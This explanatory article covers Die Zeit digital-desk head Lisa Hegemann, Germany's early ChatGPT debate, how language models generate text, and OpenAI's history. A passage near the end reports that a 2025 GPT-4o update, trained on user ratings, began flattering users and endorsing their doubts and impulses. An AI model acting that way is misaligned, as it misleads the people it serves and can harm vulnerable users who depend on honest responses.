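# Lisa Hegemann's reporting on ChatGPT, OpenAI and the generative AI boom

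## Who is Lisa Hegemann, and what was the German debate about ChatGPT?

Lisa Hegemann is a German journalist who heads the digital desk of Die Zeit, a national weekly newspaper based in Hamburg. The desk's subjects include generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or code from patterns learned in large amounts of data. ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, brought the technology to the general public. Germans began arguing about it almost at once in newspapers, schools and parliaments, and this debate was the background to technology reporting for German audiences in the following months.

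Hegemann also co-hosts Die Zeit's fortnightly podcast *Geht da noch was?* (roughly, "Any room for improvement?") with Rose Tremlett, a development editor at the paper. The podcast is about small everyday struggles, such as tidying up or keeping a sensible to-do list. The publisher's notes for the podcast describe Hegemann as head of the digital desk. Most recent episodes have little to do with technology. Two from April and May 2026, for example, deal with self-discipline and how to argue well with a partner.

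The episode of 18 May 2026 is an exception. A listener suggested it, and it is for people who feel they missed the start of AI and want to catch up without embarrassment. The notes divide the public since 2022 into three groups. The first uses AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, to optimise their whole lives. The second tried ChatGPT once in 2022 and has been sure ever since that AI is overrated. The third long felt much the same, but grew uneasy early in 2026, when the programmer Matt Shumer wrote in a widely shared text that AI had taken over important parts of his job and would soon do the same to everyone.

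The guest is Sebastian Horn, deputy editor-in-chief of Die Zeit and its "Director AI", who explains which model suits which purpose. Henrik Oerding, an editor on the digital desk, describes programming his own website with Claude Code, a coding tool from the AI company Anthropic. David Will, a trainee, built himself an AI assistant and gave a program called OpenClaw control of his computer, but he has reservations about recommending it. This all comes from the publisher's light-hearted promotional text, so it is poor evidence of Hegemann's own opinion of AI. Articles by others on her desk, such as Oerding's on Claude Code, are also poor evidence of her opinion, although a desk head usually plans and edits coverage as well as writing some of it.

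### Die Zeit and its website

Die Zeit first appeared in February 1946. It has a reputation for long articles and a centre-left liberal outlook, and many Germans count it among the country's newspapers of record. In 2020 its circulation was about 574,000 print and 186,000 digital copies.

Die Zeit's website became known as Zeit Online, and it has long done more than post the printed articles. According to *Jochen Wegner*, an undated biography of the site's editor-in-chief from WAN-IFRA, the world association of news publishers, Zeit Online had a newsroom of 90 editors in Berlin, and Wegner also sat on the weekly's editorial board. *Why Zeit Online created team to lead investigative and data stories*, an article on the trade site Journalism.co.uk, covers a senior team that the site set up to lead large investigations with the rest of the newsroom. The two brands have since moved closer together.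 Die Zeit's *Apple macht neuen Anlauf bei Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2026), a June news item on Apple's new attempt at AI, appeared under the name "DIE ZEIT", although the site's social media handle was still @zeitonline. "Digital" is one of about two dozen sections in the site's menu, alongside politics, business, family and sport.

Wegner's biography calls Zeit Online "Germany's most popular premium news site", which is a promotional claim more than a measurement. The site is "premium" in that it mixes free items with articles for subscribers, so part of its audience pays for it. Its range of sections also gives it a general audience, and few of its readers could be expected to know in 2022 what a language model was.

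### How a language model produces an answer

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a generative AI system trained to predict text. The procedure is simple to describe:

1. The software cuts the user's question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into numbers.
2. From these numbers the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary: how likely is it that this one comes next?
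3. The software picks one of the likely tokens, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the text.
4. It repeats the calculation on the lengthened text, and goes on until the model produces a signal to stop.

In mathematical terms the model assigns a probability to a whole text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each one calculated in the light of everything before it:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

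Here w₁ is the first token, and the vertical bar means "given". After "The capital of France is", a well-trained model gives "Paris" a probability close to one. After "My favourite colour is", it spreads its probability over several colours.

The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. *ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung* (Albrecht, 2023), a study for the German parliament, the Bundestag, gives an early German account of this process. Training has two phases. In the first, the model processes huge quantities of text, largely without human supervision. Each time it predicts a token badly, a training program changes the parameters slightly to make the right token more probable. In the second, developers use human feedback to tune the model for its purpose, which for ChatGPT is conversation on any subject.

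According to Albrecht, this worked so well because of the transformer, a type of neural network in use since 2017. It converts language into mathematical form so efficiently that developers could greatly enlarge both the models and the amount of training text. Albrecht says the model behind ChatGPT has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion text fragments. OpenAI published these figures in 2020 for an earlier model, GPT-3, so they are best read as an order of magnitude.

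Nothing in the four steps checks whether a sentence is true, so a language model can present a false statement as fact, which is known as a hallucination. For example, a user might ask in which year a small village's church was finished, when no text in the training data gives the date. The data still contains thousands of sentences of the form "The church dates from 17…", so a year is a far more probable continuation than "I don't know". The model may well answer "1764", in the same confident tone it would use to name the capital of France. Training can make "I don't know" more likely in such cases, and a model with access to a search engine can look the date up. The free version of ChatGPT in early 2023, on which Albrecht concentrated, had no such access.

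Albrecht found that the system's statements were often factually wrong, but saw the greater danger in how hard the errors were to notice, since the language was good and the answers came without references. People are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's results uncritically and act on them. Albrecht therefore concluded that responsible use is limited to fields in which users can judge the quality of the answer, or in which factual accuracy matters less. This rule permits a lawyer to have a letter drafted and a teacher to collect ideas for a lesson, but it rules out the most natural use of a chatbot, asking it something one does not know.

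### OpenAI and the release of ChatGPT

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and several AI researchers founded OpenAI in San Francisco in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. In 2019 it added a commercial arm to raise the money that large models require, and Microsoft became its most important investor. Its language models already had a following among programmers before 2022. ChatGPT made one of them available on a free website where anyone could type a question in ordinary language, including German.

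A million people signed up for ChatGPT within five days. By early February 2023, it reportedly had 100 million monthly active users. Albrecht notes that no online service had grown that fast before; TikTok had needed about nine months to reach that mark and Instagram two and a half years. Google and other competitors released similar systems, and on 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable successor model.

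### The early debate in Germany

German politicians were quick to try the chatbot in public. On 15 December 2022, fifteen days after the release, the state parliament of Baden-Württemberg heard a speech that ChatGPT had written for the Greens. The parliaments of Schleswig-Holstein and Hamburg followed within seven weeks, as did the European Parliament. ChatGPT was also used in preparing the official answer to a written question from Nicole Gohlke, a Bundestag member for the party Die Linke, which became known only afterwards. Albrecht collected these cases along with newspaper columns, a Christmas sermon and several scientific papers. In one of the papers, the chatbot's part was at first concealed from the journal's reviewers.

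Most of the speeches were stunts, and they show curiosity more than any settled view. Albrecht's study is a better guide to what people hoped and feared. The Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag published it as a background paper on 21 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release. The office advises members of parliament on the consequences of new technology, and a KIT institute has run it since 1990. The research committee members responsible for technology assessment had requested the paper. Its purpose was to collect reliable information and frame questions for further study, with little emphasis on concrete proposals.

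Albrecht thought that software could take over at least part of any work that consists of handling text, including programming, and that this could affect occupations that earlier waves of automation had barely touched. Because people can address such a system in everyday language, it could also give them an easy way to operate other computer programs. Cheaper translation and simplification of texts could help people who struggle with official German. The study's scenarios include an assistant inside office software, a chatbot that supports the treatment of mental illness, another that answers citizens' questions to public authorities, and automated journalism. Newsrooms were therefore covering a technology that could change their own work.

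But computer-generated text was also expected to multiply without anyone being able to recognise it. Fraudsters could use the models for spam and for more effective phishing, the theft of passwords through deceptive messages. Large amounts of disinformation could undermine trust in the public debate through which a democracy forms its opinions. Albrecht reported that the available remedies, software to detect AI text and better media education, were not yet considered effective enough. Fairness was also a concern, because some people are better at using such systems than others and Albrecht expected the cost of using them to rise.

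The argument was most intense in schools and universities. Teachers hoped ChatGPT would relieve them of routine work and allow new ways of teaching. They also feared that pupils would no longer learn basic skills, and that exams would become pointless if candidates could pass them with hardly any effort. Researchers could not trace its statements back to their sources, because a language model keeps no link between what it has learned and the documents it learned from.

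Data protection and copyright received less attention. Albrecht covers both in about two pages of a chapter on law and sustainability, compared with twelve pages on education and research. Privacy is one of the objections to ChatGPT in the classroom, but the legal problem extends beyond schools. European law requires a legal basis for using personal data and gives people a right to have false statements about them corrected. A language model consists of billions of parameters and has no file on a person that somebody could correct.

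Albrecht stresses that training relies on human labour, mostly unpaid or comparatively badly paid, because the material is mainly text that people have put on the internet. This raises the question of copyright. Since 2021 German law has allowed the copying of lawfully accessible works for automated analysis, unless the rights holder has reserved that use. In early 2023 it was an open question whether this covered training a commercial chatbot, and publishers had an obvious interest in the answer because their archives are attractive training material.

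Albrecht warned that technological hypes bring attention and public debate but often rest on exaggerated expectations and end in disappointment, as had recently happened with voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa. The warning was reasonable at the time, but the comparison has not held up as a forecast. By 2026 Oerding could use an AI tool to program a website, and Die Zeit had a director for the technology. Albrecht's point that hype can distract from the conditions under which companies develop and deploy a technology has held up better.

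Albrecht saw a need for regulation because public research institutions were losing importance and development was concentrating in a few private companies with enough money and computing power. Albrecht wanted rules that would limit undesirable developments without obstructing innovation, and considered cross-border initiatives especially suitable, above all the European Union's planned law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission had proposed that law in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT, with risk categories that depended largely on a system's purpose. A chatbot that writes sermons, computer programs and parliamentary speeches has no single purpose, and in the spring of 2023 legislators were still working out how to treat it. The EU adopted the law in 2024, with separate rules for such general-purpose models.

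## What did her articles say about ChatGPT, OpenAI and its rivals?

Thirteen searches found no articles by Hegemann on ChatGPT, OpenAI, rival American laboratories or the social effects of generative AI, so there is no basis for describing her arguments or comparing her forecasts with later events. She may well have written such articles. The searches reached hardly any of Die Zeit's website beyond a few items from June 2026, and none specifically covered Microsoft's investment in OpenAI or the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

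The main events at OpenAI and its rivals since ChatGPT's release are well documented, but they don't show which ones Hegemann covered or what she thought of them.

### Microsoft, Google and the first rivals

On 23 January 2023 Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI, which press reports put at ten billion dollars. Microsoft wanted OpenAI's models for its own products, and two weeks later it added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing.

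Google had developed the transformer but had been slow to offer the public a chatbot. It announced one called Bard on 6 February. An advertisement showed an answer from Bard that wrongly credited the James Webb telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. The error was an ordinary hallucination that Google's staff had evidently missed. Google's parent company lost about 100 billion dollars in market value on the day the mistake became widely known.

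When OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, it kept the model's size and training data secret, citing competition and safety. Outside researchers could test the model's answers but not examine how OpenAI had built it. In July, Meta by contrast let developers download its Llama 2 model and run it on their own machines. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021, had by then released a chatbot called Claude.

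### Altman's dismissal and return

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board could do this because the original non-profit still controlled the commercial arm. Its directors were supposed to serve the mission of developing AI to benefit humanity, even at investors' expense. Microsoft had invested billions but had no seat on the board.

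The directors gave no details. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

The broadcaster DW quoted the digital rights activist Fanny Hidvegi, who thought the crisis highlighted how much power was concentrating in a few corporate leaders. The outcome supports her view, because OpenAI had designed its board to restrain the company's commercial side, yet the directors lost within days of first using their strongest power. But Altman's victory also depended on the employees, many of whom had a financial stake in the company's success.

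The reasons for Altman's dismissal came out slowly. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted for it, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had repeatedly withheld information. A law firm's review for OpenAI concluded that the dismissal was caused by a breakdown of trust, not by concerns about product safety. It also found that Altman's conduct did not require removal, and he rejoined the board in March 2024.

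In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The non-profit kept control and a stake of about 26 percent, slightly less than Microsoft's 27 percent.

### Attachment to chatbots

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed older models from ChatGPT at the same time. Many users protested, and some who were attached to GPT-4o, a model with a warmer manner, wrote that they had lost a companion. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days.

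That November, Zeit Online published an article on people who confide in chatbots. Its author is unconfirmed, so it cannot be attributed to Hegemann. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development summarized the article in *Sogar die Macher wissen nicht, wie ihr Chatbot reagiert* ("Even the makers don't know how their chatbot will react", 2025). According to the summary, Mengchen Dong, a researcher at the institute, observes that young people in particular increasingly share very private and distressing matters with AI, especially because it is available around the clock. She warns against this emotional attachment.

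OpenAI had published figures on the most serious cases a few weeks earlier. It estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or more than a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. These people depend on the chatbot responding well, but the figure does not show that it caused their distress. Some of them may have had nobody else to talk to at that hour.

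OpenAI could not always predict how ChatGPT would respond. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. OpenAI had given more weight in training to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to rate agreement highly, so the training made agreement more likely. The company's standard tests had not measured flattery, and it released the update even though some of its testers had felt that something was slightly off.

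### Hidden labour and security

The work behind chatbots also drew criticism. *Handreichung zu KI-Tools für Studierende*, a student guide to AI tools from HSBI, a university of applied sciences in Bielefeld, mentions workers in Kenya who earned less than two dollars an hour for labelling traumatising texts. Time magazine had reported in January 2023 that they worked for an OpenAI contractor. They marked passages describing violence and sexual abuse so that software could learn to recognise such material and keep it away from users. The guide also lists electricity use and carbon emissions, and raises the same concern about fairness as Albrecht. Its references include a zeit.de page whose author is also unconfirmed.

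By 2026 the business pages were also covering the security risks of new models. Benzing (2026) reported in *Anthropic veröffentlicht einen Teil von umstrittenem KI-Modell*, published by Die Zeit on 9 June, that Anthropic had released a restricted version of its disputed Mythos model to the public and that German authorities were warning of cyberattacks using it. A model that is good at programming can search software for flaws, which helps both the people who fix them and attackers.
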